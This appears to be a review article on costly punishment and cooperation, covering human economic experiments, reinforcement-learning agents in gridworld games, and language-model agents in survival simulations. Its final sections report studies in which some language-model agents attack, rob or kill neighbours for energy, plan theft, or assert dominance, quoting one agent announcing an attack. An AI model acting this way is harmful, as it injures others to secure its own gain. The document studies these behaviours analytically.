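People who chose the group without sanctions earned more at first, so their choice looks sensible. But contributions in that group then collapsed. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the group without them, and people moved to the group with sanctions.

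Some of the initial difference arose because people who chose sanctions in the first round were already more willing to contribute. This sorting can't explain the rest, because the same people changed their behavior when they switched to the sanctioning institution. Four in five gave more, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything within one round.

Gürerk also tested rewards and punishment separately. An institution with only punishment did as well as one with both, but one with only rewards started well and then declined. Contributors mostly rewarded other contributors, so free riders lost little by continuing to free ride. Rewards also have to continue for as long as people cooperate, whereas the threat of punishment requires no spending while everyone obeys. People who could do both assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, while all the language models that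 Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested in their version of the game rewarded more than they punished.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Results from five of the seven laboratories met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players were in the sanctioning institution at the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than outsiders. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions largely failed to replicate, as more than half of the players in each city chose them in the first round.

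Second-order free riding was common in the replication. Depending on the city, 16% to 30% of high contributors punished, and the rest left punishing to them. Cooperation survived because there was less and less to punish. By the end of the original experiment, the earnings of high contributors who punished were less than 2% below those of high contributors who didn't. A group can evidently tolerate a lot of second-order free riding if a minority bears the early cost of punishing.

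### Punishing the generous, and striking back

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Punishment again cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the person punished.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
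|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions in Boston and Muscat started at similar levels but ended far apart. People punished free riders to a similar degree in nearly every city, but in some cities they were just as harsh toward people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish did not significantly change contributions in five of the 16 cities.

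Revenge is one likely cause of antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, players punished more antisocially after being punished in the previous round. They could not see who had punished them, so they may have guessed that it was a high contributor and punished one in return. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including wanting to come out ahead and resenting people whose generosity makes others look bad.

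Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people more readily excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. These correlations compare 16 groups of students with national averages, so they can't show that a weak rule of law causes antisocial punishment. But private punishment worked worst where the rule of law was weak, which is evidence against the idea that it makes up for poor legal enforcement.

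In these games, people who were punished could only guess who had punished them. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) let them retaliate against their punishers. Around a quarter of punishments provoked retaliation. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. In an earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), cooperation declined whether or not the groups' members changed.

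Retaliation makes the second-order problem worse than in the seven-player calculation, where a lone punisher pays 6 tokens. If the target can spend 6 tokens on retaliation, the punisher loses another 18 and would need six rounds of full cooperation to recover, while the bystanders still pay nothing.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that a long horizon helped punishment raise earnings. Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested this in games of 30 rounds. Punishment raised earnings when nobody could take revenge. When players could punish more freely and retaliate, groups with punishment earned no more than groups without it. The favourable results from long games may therefore depend on a rule that protects punishers from their targets. Players in a gridworld don't have that protection, because anyone can usually attack anyone.

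### Fines and talk in a common pool

Punishment works differently when people draw on a shared resource instead of paying into a shared fund. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, reports the classic experiment. Its title refers to Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words.

Eight people each had 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment, which paid 5 units per token, and a common pool. If the group put X tokens in the pool altogether, it paid out

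23X − 0.25X²

and each player received a share in proportion to what they had put in. The second term represents crowding: each additional token lowers the return on everybody else's. The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool, which yields 324 units more than the safe investment would have paid on the same tokens. A player looking only to its own return will put in 8 if the others do. That makes 64 tokens and an extra yield of 128 units, about 40% of the maximum.

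In some versions of the game, players could pay a fee to fine one another. In some, they could also discuss the problem face to face, either once or before every round.

| Rules | Extra yield, as a share of the maximum | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
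| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

People who could neither talk to nor fine each other did worse than theory predicts for selfish players. People who could only fine each other used the pool more sensibly, but they spent so much on fining that they ended up poorer. A single conversation, which cost nothing, did more good than fines.

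The groups that did best talked, agreed on a plan and chose to have fines, which they rarely needed to use. They may also have been unusually cooperative to begin with, since other groups had the same choice and rejected fines. The groups that rejected fines reached about 56%, much the same as groups that had one discussion and no option to fine.

Fehr and Gächter point out that players in the 1992 experiment could expect to profit from punishing, because they stayed together, could recognise one another by their past behaviour and did not know when the game would end. The results therefore don't show whether players would have punished if they had expected no profit.

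A player in this experiment still makes one decision at a time and knows the formula. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, including Ostrom, built a game much closer to a gridworld for *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010). Groups of five people steered figures around a shared screen of 29 by 29 squares, collecting tokens worth money. They all moved in real time, in rounds of four minutes. An empty square was more likely to grow a new token if the squares around it held tokens, much as in the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues, so a group that stripped an area bare lost everything that would have grown there.

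In some rounds, players could pay 1 token to remove 2 from another player. In others, they could exchange text messages beforehand, or do both. This let Janssen and colleagues separate the effects of punishment and communication. Players used the fines, but fines without communication didn't raise the group's total harvest, even before subtracting their cost. Communication did raise the harvest, and punishment was associated with larger harvests only when players could also talk.

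What a fined player can learn helps explain why this result differs from those of the public goods experiments. In Fehr and Gächter's game, players see how much each person contributed, and someone fined for contributing too little can contribute more. In the foraging game, a player may be fined for moving too fast, taking the last token in a patch or entering an area that someone else regarded as theirs, and cannot tell from the fine which it was. A group that can talk can first agree on a rule, such as dividing the screen into areas or waiting before harvesting, so that the reason for a fine is clear. The size of the fine and the time it takes to punish may also matter. Spending 1 token removes only 2 from the fined player, compared with 3 in the public goods game, and a player who stops to punish has less time to collect tokens.

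### Why people pay to punish

Self-interest is the simplest explanation, but it accounts for only some of the results. A punisher pays now and benefits when the target contributes later. This is consistent with people contributing more in fixed groups than among strangers, and with players adjusting their behaviour when they knew they had fifty rounds. It can't explain why people punished strangers they would never meet again, or why they punished in the last round.

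Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest of the group gave 14, 16 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average anger was 5.7. It fell to 3.8 when the others had given only 3, 5 and 7. People who imagined being the free rider expected others to be even angrier. Anger also makes a threat to punish credible, because a furious person will carry it out even when they gain nothing by it. But the answers were about imagined situations and came from people who had not played the game, so they don't show that the angriest players were the ones who punished.

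*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* provides a more direct test. Players did not learn about any punishment until the session was over, so being punished could not change anyone's behaviour during the game. They still paid to punish, which suggests that they wanted free riders to lose money. Contributions also stayed up, presumably because players guessed that punishment was happening.

Others attribute costly punishment to a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the seven-player game, a lone free rider finishes 20 tokens ahead of each contributor. If the six contributors each pay 1 token to punish the free rider, the gap shrinks to 3. Economists have shown that even a minority of people who dislike inequality can sustain full cooperation if they can punish. But in many of Herrmann and colleagues' groups, people punished players who had contributed and earned the same as they had. Spite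 or revenge would explain this, but a dislike of inequality does not.

These accounts describe what moves people when they pay to punish, but they do not explain why evolution would have produced people who throw away resources in this way. Some biologists regard this behavior as a mistake. They argue that our ancestors lived in small groups where they met the same people repeatedly, so a reputation for hitting back was worth having, and that people in a laboratory react as though they were still in such a group. But the players plainly noticed whether they were among partners or strangers and how many rounds they had left. They may still have been unable to suppress a feeling that usually serves them well.

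Gürerk favours an explanation from cultural evolution, in which people join groups that do well and copy their members' behaviour, including punishment. In the experiment, 63% of those who moved to the sanctioning institution began punishing as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving it to others. Where nearly everybody cooperates, punishing costs so little that a slight tendency to conform is enough to sustain it. But newcomers had also just left a group ruined by free riders, so they may have punished out of anger or to protect their new earnings, which would look the same as copying.

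### How punishment can stabilise almost any rule

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson treated the second-order problem more generally in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their mathematical model, people meet in groups, decide whether to cooperate, and then decide whether to punish. Strategies that earn more become more common.

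In the model, if a single punisher gains more from the others' cooperation than it loses by coercing them, punishers can persist alongside people who cooperate only after being punished, and sometimes alongside people who cooperate but never punish. This mixture resembles the one in Gürerk's experiment. In larger groups, a punisher has more people to coerce, so this condition for persistence is harder to meet.

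The other result concerns what Boyd and Richerson call moralistic strategies. A moralist cooperates and punishes both players who don't cooperate and players who fail to punish. If nearly everyone in a group is a moralist, second-order free riding no longer benefits the free rider. In the seven-player game, a player who refuses to punish an offender saves 1 token but loses 15 if the five remaining players each spend 1 token to punish the refusal.

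The same argument applies to harmful rules. Suppose the rule is to destroy 5 tokens every round. A player who disobeys saves 5 tokens but loses 18 when the other six punish it. Everyone therefore obeys, nobody has to pay for punishment, and the group is 35 tokens a round poorer than it would be without the rule. The "anything else" in the title refers to behaviour like this. Boyd and Richerson showed that moralists can keep any costly behaviour in place, whether or not it benefits anyone, as long as the penalty for disobeying is large enough.

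Most of the experiments with people do not test this mechanism, because players could not identify and penalise those who had failed to punish. Players still punished free riders, so their motive was not fear of being penalised for not punishing.

The model also explains how a rule survives better than it explains how one starts. In the seven-player game, a single moralist among six free riders would have to spend 6 tokens punishing each of them, or 36 in all, but has an allowance of 20. Some other process has to bring the first punishers together. In Gürerk's experiment, players chose their institution, and those willing to punish, who were at least 15% of all players, joined the same one at the outset.

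The model also does not predict which rule a group will adopt. One proposal is that groups with useful rules outcompete groups with harmful ones because they grow richer and attract newcomers. Gächter, Renner and Sefton, as quoted in the magazine Reason, regard their fifty-round results as support for such theories, which require punishment to raise a group's earnings as well as its cooperation. The experiments with retaliation weaken that support, since punishment did not make groups richer in them.

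Herrmann and colleagues found that in most cities, among people who gave at least as much as their punisher, those who gave more received less punishment. If punishment were enforcing a rule against generosity, the most generous people should have received the most. The pattern fits revenge, or a clumsy attempt to get everyone to give more, better than it fits such a rule. The low contributions in cities such as Athens and Muscat may therefore not be an example of punishment holding a harmful rule in place.

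## Taking, territory and punishment among reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike the people in those experiments, a reinforcement-learning agent starts with no experience of property or of being cheated, so if it ends up attacking its rivals, something in its training must have rewarded that. Most of the results below date from 2017 to 2023 and come from networks that are tiny by current standards. Those in Gathering had two hidden layers of 32 units.

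### Gathering: when it pays to fire

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how long a collected apple takes to grow back and how long a player stays out of the game after being hit twice. They trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under each combination. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both players were in the game.

Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Firing takes time that the agent could spend collecting apples, and it helps the agent only later, while the rival is away. If apples regrow faster than one agent can pick them, the rival's absence brings no benefit. The differences between settings appeared early in training, and any later change in the firing rate was almost always an increase.

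Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents from the rich settings against aggressive ones from the poor settings. When the resulting scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player did better by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but both did better if neither was aggressive than if both were. Two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

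The design of the agents mattered too.

| Change to the agents | Effect on firing | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More | The gain from removing a rival comes later |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less | Practice helps dodging more than aiming |
| Larger network | More | Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples |

An apple collected 25 steps after a shot is worth 0.78 of an apple collected now if the discount factor is 0.99, but it would be worth only 0.07 if the factor were 0.9, and an agent would have little reason to shoot.

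Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the first game but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in the same study in which two agents earn more by catching prey together. In both games, the extra capacity helped agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated.

### Commons Harvest: overuse, then fighting

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, now usually called Commons Harvest, an apple's chance of regrowing at each step depends on how many other apples are within two squares. The chance is 10% with five or more, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A single hit from the beam removes a player for 25 steps. Neither player gains or loses points directly from the hit, so the shooter loses only time.

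Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the group's behaviour:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step episode it is about 500 if they collect at a steady pace, and about 250 if they collect steadily but run out halfway.
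- Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out.

On a large open map, training went through three phases.

| Phase | Episodes | What the agents did | What happened to the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Naïvety" | Up to about 900 | Wandered, learned to find dense patches, stopped firing | Remained plentiful |
| "Tragedy" | About 900 to 1,500 | Harvested as fast as they could | Gone by about step 500 |
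| "Maturity" | From about 1,500 | Fired at one another, at first only when apples were scarce | Lasted the whole episode |

At the worst point, the agents collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when acting at random, because they had become better at harvesting and depleted the supply. Efficiency and sustainability later recovered to slightly above their original levels, but peace kept falling.

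Fighting kept some agents out of the game, so fewer agents were harvesting. The agents had not learned restraint. In a group of twelve, for example, 120 hits an episode would keep three agents out at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to hit each other, sustainability was considerably lower.

They also estimated that, after 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with a policy of firing than without one, however many others fired. So the equilibrium was for everyone to fire, although the group would have collected the most if seven of its members had not fired. The agents were competing for apples and had no rule to enforce, so their firing was not punishment in any useful sense.

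### Private patches

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since the apples it left were still there for it later. To test whether an agent in a crowd would do the same if it could keep others away, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map, drove the others off and kept the apples there growing. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining area, and each collected less than the agent with the beam.

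The agent with the beam holds the patch by force and keeps it only as long as it can hit intruders. Although this looks like private property, the other agents have no beam with which to dispute the patch, so their absence doesn't show that they recognise a claim to it.

In another experiment, all twelve agents could fire, and the researchers varied the layout of the walls. Inequality was higher on maps whose regions had a single entrance, which is easier to guard, than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, but never did when one region had denser apples.

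### Giving food away to be left alone

Agents in these two games hold nothing that others could steal, but in the Trading Game of Garbus and Pollack, agents carry food and can put it down. Four agents forage for fruits and greens by day and gather around a campfire at night, because they lose points in the dark. Eating both foods together earns 1 point per step, and eating only one earns 0.1. The game has no action for trading, stealing or attacking.

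After about 55,000 rounds of training, agents began to swap food. Two agents stand a square apart, each puts down half a unit of food, and they change places. Half a unit lasts five steps, so a swap adds about 4.5 points for each agent. The gap between them protects against cheating. When the researchers took control of one agent and tried to keep both portions, its partner always took its own food back. When they instead controlled an agent from another pair, they intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs they tried.

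In four of the five main trials, the agents formed two trading pairs. In the fifth, two agents shared a fruit patch, which left one agent too many for the usual pairs. An agent with spare greens dropped some away from its trading partner. The third agent went to collect them, and the other two swapped without interference. When the researchers prevented the agent from dropping the greens, the third agent stood in the way and took fruit meant for the swap.

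Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, but agents in this game could not fight over food, so the giver was avoiding a lost swap rather than a fight. Half a unit of one food is worth about half a point when eaten alone, so the giver loses little to protect a gain of 4.5. This is theft only in a loose sense, since the giver puts the food down before anyone takes it. It is closer to giving food in return for not interfering. The behaviour also appeared in three of ten trials with uneven food supplies, so it recurs but is not the usual outcome.

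### Envy and guilt as rewards

None of these agents paid to enforce a rule. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced the time-out with a fine that costs the user 1 point and the target 50. Ordinary agents still failed to cooperate, so the researchers changed what counted as reward. They borrowed a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

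adjusted reward = own reward − α × (sum of others' leads) / (N − 1) − β × (sum of own leads) / (N − 1)

The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Rewards arrive at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they age.

Suppose an agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best, has 10 points and each of its four rivals has 20. Its adjusted reward is 10 − 50 = −40. Fining one rival reduces the agent to 9 points and the rival to −30, but raises the agent's adjusted reward to about −33.

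| | Harvest: agents must hold back | Cleanup: agents must clean a river so that apples grow |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | One envious agent in five made the harvest sustainable | No improvement |
| Guilt | Small improvement when all five had it | Large improvement when all five had it, with two doing most of the cleaning |

In Harvest, an agent that takes too much immediately gets ahead of the others, so envious agents fine the right target at the right time. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared. In Cleanup, a fine can discourage idleness, but it doesn't teach the idle agent that cleaning produces apples.

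Envy saved the commons, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Envious agents also punished agents that had done nothing wrong. In a small test game, one agent had twice as many apples as another, and the one with fewer could press a button that destroyed the other's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed the button, while ordinary agents left it alone because pressing it gained them nothing.

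### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

Enforcing a rule also takes skill, since an agent has to spot an offender, chase it and aim. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn this skill. Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, gathered coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. An agent lost 20 points for firing the beam, and its target lost 35.

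The researchers could also declare a berry colour taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour to the others, and hitting it then earned the shooter a net 15 points. Enforcement was therefore profitable, unlike costly punishment as economists define it, so agents had no incentive to leave it to others. The group still lost 20 points on each correct hit and 55 on each mistaken one. Since a poisoned agent lost 3 points on every later berry, a correct hit that prevented one poisoning made up for the group's loss after seven berries.

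Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came too late to connect with a particular berry. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, they learned to avoid it, and groups earned more reward even after subtracting losses from punishment. A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" had no direct benefit, yet agents learned to avoid the poison faster with it. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stretches, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth and fifth, but the advantage did not last.

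Their explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing early in training, because agents chase an offender in the same way whichever berry it ate. Once punishment is reliable, agents can learn from it what to avoid. Hits on offenders did rise before agents began eating fewer taboo berries. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training also spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. That correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker with two (−0.39, p = 0.15), with 15 populations in each condition.

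Agents in a population influence one another, which makes correlations like these hard to interpret. The researchers therefore took copies of agents from different points in training and put each in a room with only one berry or one offender. Agents trained with the silly rule went after offenders sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more.

In an earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the silly rule tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was irregular. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into hitting innocent agents, while those with two taboos did not. In both versions, the experimenters supplied the rule and the bounty for enforcing it, so the results can't explain where rules come from.

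### Learning the rule from the punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a motive to punish as others do, but did not specify what to punish. Each agent has a second network, trained on a public record of who zapped whom and what the target looked like, that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent receives a bonus for zapping when the network predicts disapproval and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not.

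In one game, agents could replant berries as red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents preferred red and half green, but they all gained if the group settled on one colour. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate, so the others could see who was free riding. Over 20 runs, groups of agents with the second network settled on a dominant colour more often and earned more than groups of ordinary agents, even after losses from being punished. They did not zap less than ordinary agents, and in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, they zapped more and still earned more, so the gain must have come from how they used the beam.

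Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If enough agents happened to plant blue and zap others early on, the second network learned to approve of blue, and the agents then enforced it. This is a small example of Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, although here the pressure to conform came from the designers.

The method was also fragile. If the second network kept learning throughout training, the group's income rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues were not certain why, but one possibility is that once agents stop committing an offence, the network gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as an offence. They avoided the problem by freezing the network partway through training. Agents that could learn only from the punishments they saw themselves still did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as agents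 with the public record.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that giving agents a way to punish is often not enough. They built most of the decisions about punishment into the agent. A network learns which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce the punishing agent's reward, and a formula sets the fine according to how harmful the actual action was. The agent punishes less often if earlier fines have failed to change the offender's behaviour.

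In a public goods game with five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a player that contributes its whole endowment gets 0.6 back, a loss of 0.4. If all four others fine a player that gives nothing, any fine above 0.1 each should make contributing worthwhile. In training, full cooperation required fines of 0.3, or 0.2 if punishers lost little by fining. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of learning, which evidently raises the fine needed.

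In four gridworld games, the method produced more reward than the alternatives. Most of the benefit came from identifying the offence. In a game about forbidden berries, replacing the trained detector with a random one cut the group's reward from 439 to 61. These totals exclude the reward agents lost by being fined or by imposing fines, so they don't show whether punishment produced a net gain. The formula also requires agents to punish, so second-order free riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, can't occur.

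Tang and colleagues also tested a version of the approach that rewards agents for punishing in line with the group. In a two-player coin game, both agents came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins, apparently because punishing was itself rewarded.

The effect of punishment also depends on who punishes. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023; journal version 2025) compared punishment by the agent directly involved with punishment by third parties. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most, in the fewest episodes. But direct punishment produced the highest total reward, so, as in the experiments with people, the most cooperative groups did not necessarily earn the most.

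Other recent work examines how an agent recognises an existing rule. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer, either an AI model or a person, in a group of six to ten agents whose other members are scripted. The newcomer is not told the norm, but a red X marks any agent that another has sanctioned. The newcomer can finish its task without obeying the norm. The scripted agents don't learn to punish, so this tests whether a newcomer can infer a norm from its enforcement.

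### Tracing aggression to its reward

The designers of these games influenced the results by choosing the beam's effects, the bounties and the envy term. But they documented those choices, so anyone can change one and retrain the agents. For example, disabling the beam in Commons Harvest showed that fighting had been protecting the apples, and making apples plentiful in Gathering removed the reason to attack.

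Training records also show when each behaviour appears. In Commons Harvest, agents tried the beam at random, gave it up because it brought them nothing, and resumed using it around episode 1,500, when apples had become scarce enough for them to benefit from a rival's absence. Köster and colleagues could test copies of the same agent from before and after it learned to punish. Language-model agents, such as those that Mosquera and colleagues placed in Commons Harvest, can attack on their first turn, before the game has rewarded them for anything. A record of their play would show when they attacked, but not when they learned to, because that learning took place before the game began.

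## When language-model agents steal and attack in gridworlds

When a language-model agent attacks on its first turn, the cause must be its situation, the wording of its prompt, the model that chooses its actions, or its memory. Most experiments change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

### Two agents and no food

In the starkest of these tests, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side in their Sugarscape-style gridworld with no energy sources and gave each of them 20 units of energy. An agent that stood still would last about 20 turns, and one that kept walking would last about 10. Killing the neighbour at the start would give the killer another 20 units. No energy source would ever appear, but the agents couldn't know that because they saw only the squares around them.

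The prompt set no goal and listed killing another agent for its energy as an available action. In half of the trials, Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the number of trials, out of six, in which agents attacked or shared energy.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, ordinary prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
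|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages, such as 83.3% for GPT-4o, without stating the number of trials. But every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the figures for sharing fit six trials exactly. For example, two shares in one trial and none in the other five would give the reported average of 0.333 shares and standard deviation of 0.816.

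With so few trials, the percentages are imprecise. Attacks in five of six trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 99.6%, and attacks in one of six with a rate from 0.4% to 64%. The fall in GPT-4o's attacks from 83.3% to 16.7% could therefore be chance (p ≈ 0.08 by Fisher's exact test). Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between GPT-4o and the two Claude models. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and the Claude models in none of twelve (p ≈ 0.0007).

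Some agents announced these robberies. One noted that its neighbour had not answered an earlier message, then wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

### Scarcity

Every agent in the two-agent trials was short of energy, so those trials can't show how much scarcity contributed. Masumori and Ikegami also ran populations of up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps on maps with food. GPT-4o agents shared a lot there and occasionally attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked too, so starvation wasn't necessary for either model to attack. The rates can't be compared with those of the two-agent trials, because an agent in a crowd has many more neighbours and chances to attack.

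The cleanest test of scarcity is a game in which theft is impossible. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) play households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each household produces some energy by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. It can store energy in its battery, contribute to the reserve, cut its flexible use or draw on the reserve. After using the energy they produce, the four households together need 11 kWh from the reserve each round.

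The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, which is where it regrows fastest. The researchers changed only the speed of regrowth and left the prompt and the demand alone. They measured the result as a "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. (The level itself falls if heavy use damages the reserve.)

| Most the reserve can regrow per round | Households' need per round | Average reserve gap, range across the three models |
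|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 or almost 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.39 to 0.58 |

With ten runs for each model and setting, the differences between scarcity and abundance are far too large to be due to chance. Scarcity did not force the agents to drain the reserve. In the harshest setting, the four households needed 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could regrow, so each would have had to give up less than half a kilowatt-hour of its 10 to sustain it. The prompt also included a statement that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group.

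Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with calculated players that care only about their own supply. If such a player values each round at 95% of the one before, it preserves the reserve even under scarcity. At 90%, it produces gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce settings, about the same as the worst of the three models. At that rate, supply ten rounds away counts about a third as much as supply now. The agents' over-harvesting therefore looks more like impatience than well-calculated selfishness. The agents also couldn't talk or see what the others had taken, so they had little chance to agree on anything better.

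Scarcity has less consistent effects when agents can steal. In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated a town with no source of new food, where three agents played a robot, its owner and another resident. They varied the model behind the robot and used GPT-4o for the other two. The prompt made avoiding death the top priority and included the fact that people could rob or steal food. In three ordinary runs for each of five models, no robot stole anything.

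The robots had little reason to steal, so this isn't strong evidence of restraint. Each started with 15 units of food and had to eat 3 a day to stay in full health, enough for five days. They died after an average of 1.3 to 3.3 days, depending on the model, with 8 to 12 units uneaten. They starved because they managed their meals badly, so more food would not have saved them.

Chen and colleagues then gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other resident 100, and asked the robot for a plan for its first day. They repeated this ten times per model and had a language model label any wrongdoing in the plans. DeepSeek-R1's ten plans received 17 labels for stealing, o4-mini's received 2 and DeepSeek-V3's received none. The labels apply to planned activities, not acts, and each plan contains many activities, so 17 labels don't mean 17 separate decisions to steal. Apart from runs with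 prompts designed to provoke misconduct, stealing appeared in this study only when the robot had no food and a neighbour had plenty.

A hunter-gatherer simulation with newer models gives a little more support to scarcity as a cause. In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), agents gather plants, hunt, share, talk and have offspring. They can also rob, which takes health points from the victim, or fight, which does damage without benefiting the attacker. The chance of success depends on the two agents' strength but always lies between 10% and 90%. Most runs used GPT-5-mini.

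Zhou and colleagues describe killings between agents as rare and mention them in the runs where they had made food scarce, of which there were only four. Selfish agents killed one another, reasoning that a fellow selfish agent would never help them and was a deadly competitor. Agents that cared only about their families struck at selfish ones before those could attack. This fits Hobbes's argument for striking first, because the attacker feared what the other might do later. But unlike people in Hobbes's state of nature, the agents knew whom to fear, because they could see a label with each neighbour's moral type.

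The contrary evidence comes from *TerraLingua* (2026), in which researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin ran simulations of language-model agents for up to 3,000 steps on a map of 50 by 50 squares. Twenty agents start each run with 50 units of energy and live for at most 100 steps. They can give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one without killing it, reproduce, and write notes that stay on the map for others to read and change. The agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In most conditions, food is scarce and confined to a few areas.

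In every condition, agents shared energy and rarely engaged in antagonistic acts such as conflict, deception, killing or claiming territory. The researchers had tried to make some conflict likely by giving agents personality scores that included dominance and honesty, partly to offset the cooperative habits that companies train into their models.

The agents were more aggressive when plenty of food was spread over the whole map. There were about 9 labels for aggression per 100 agents, more than in the comparable scarce conditions. One agent reported taking 20 units from another and "continuing to assert dominance in the area". These agents also saw their last 20 steps instead of only the latest one, which might explain the difference. But a scarce condition with the same 20 steps produced less aggression, which suggests that the food was responsible. The authors propose that agents under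 less pressure to survive were freer to defend territory. Agents also met more often when food was everywhere, which alone would create more occasions for conflict.

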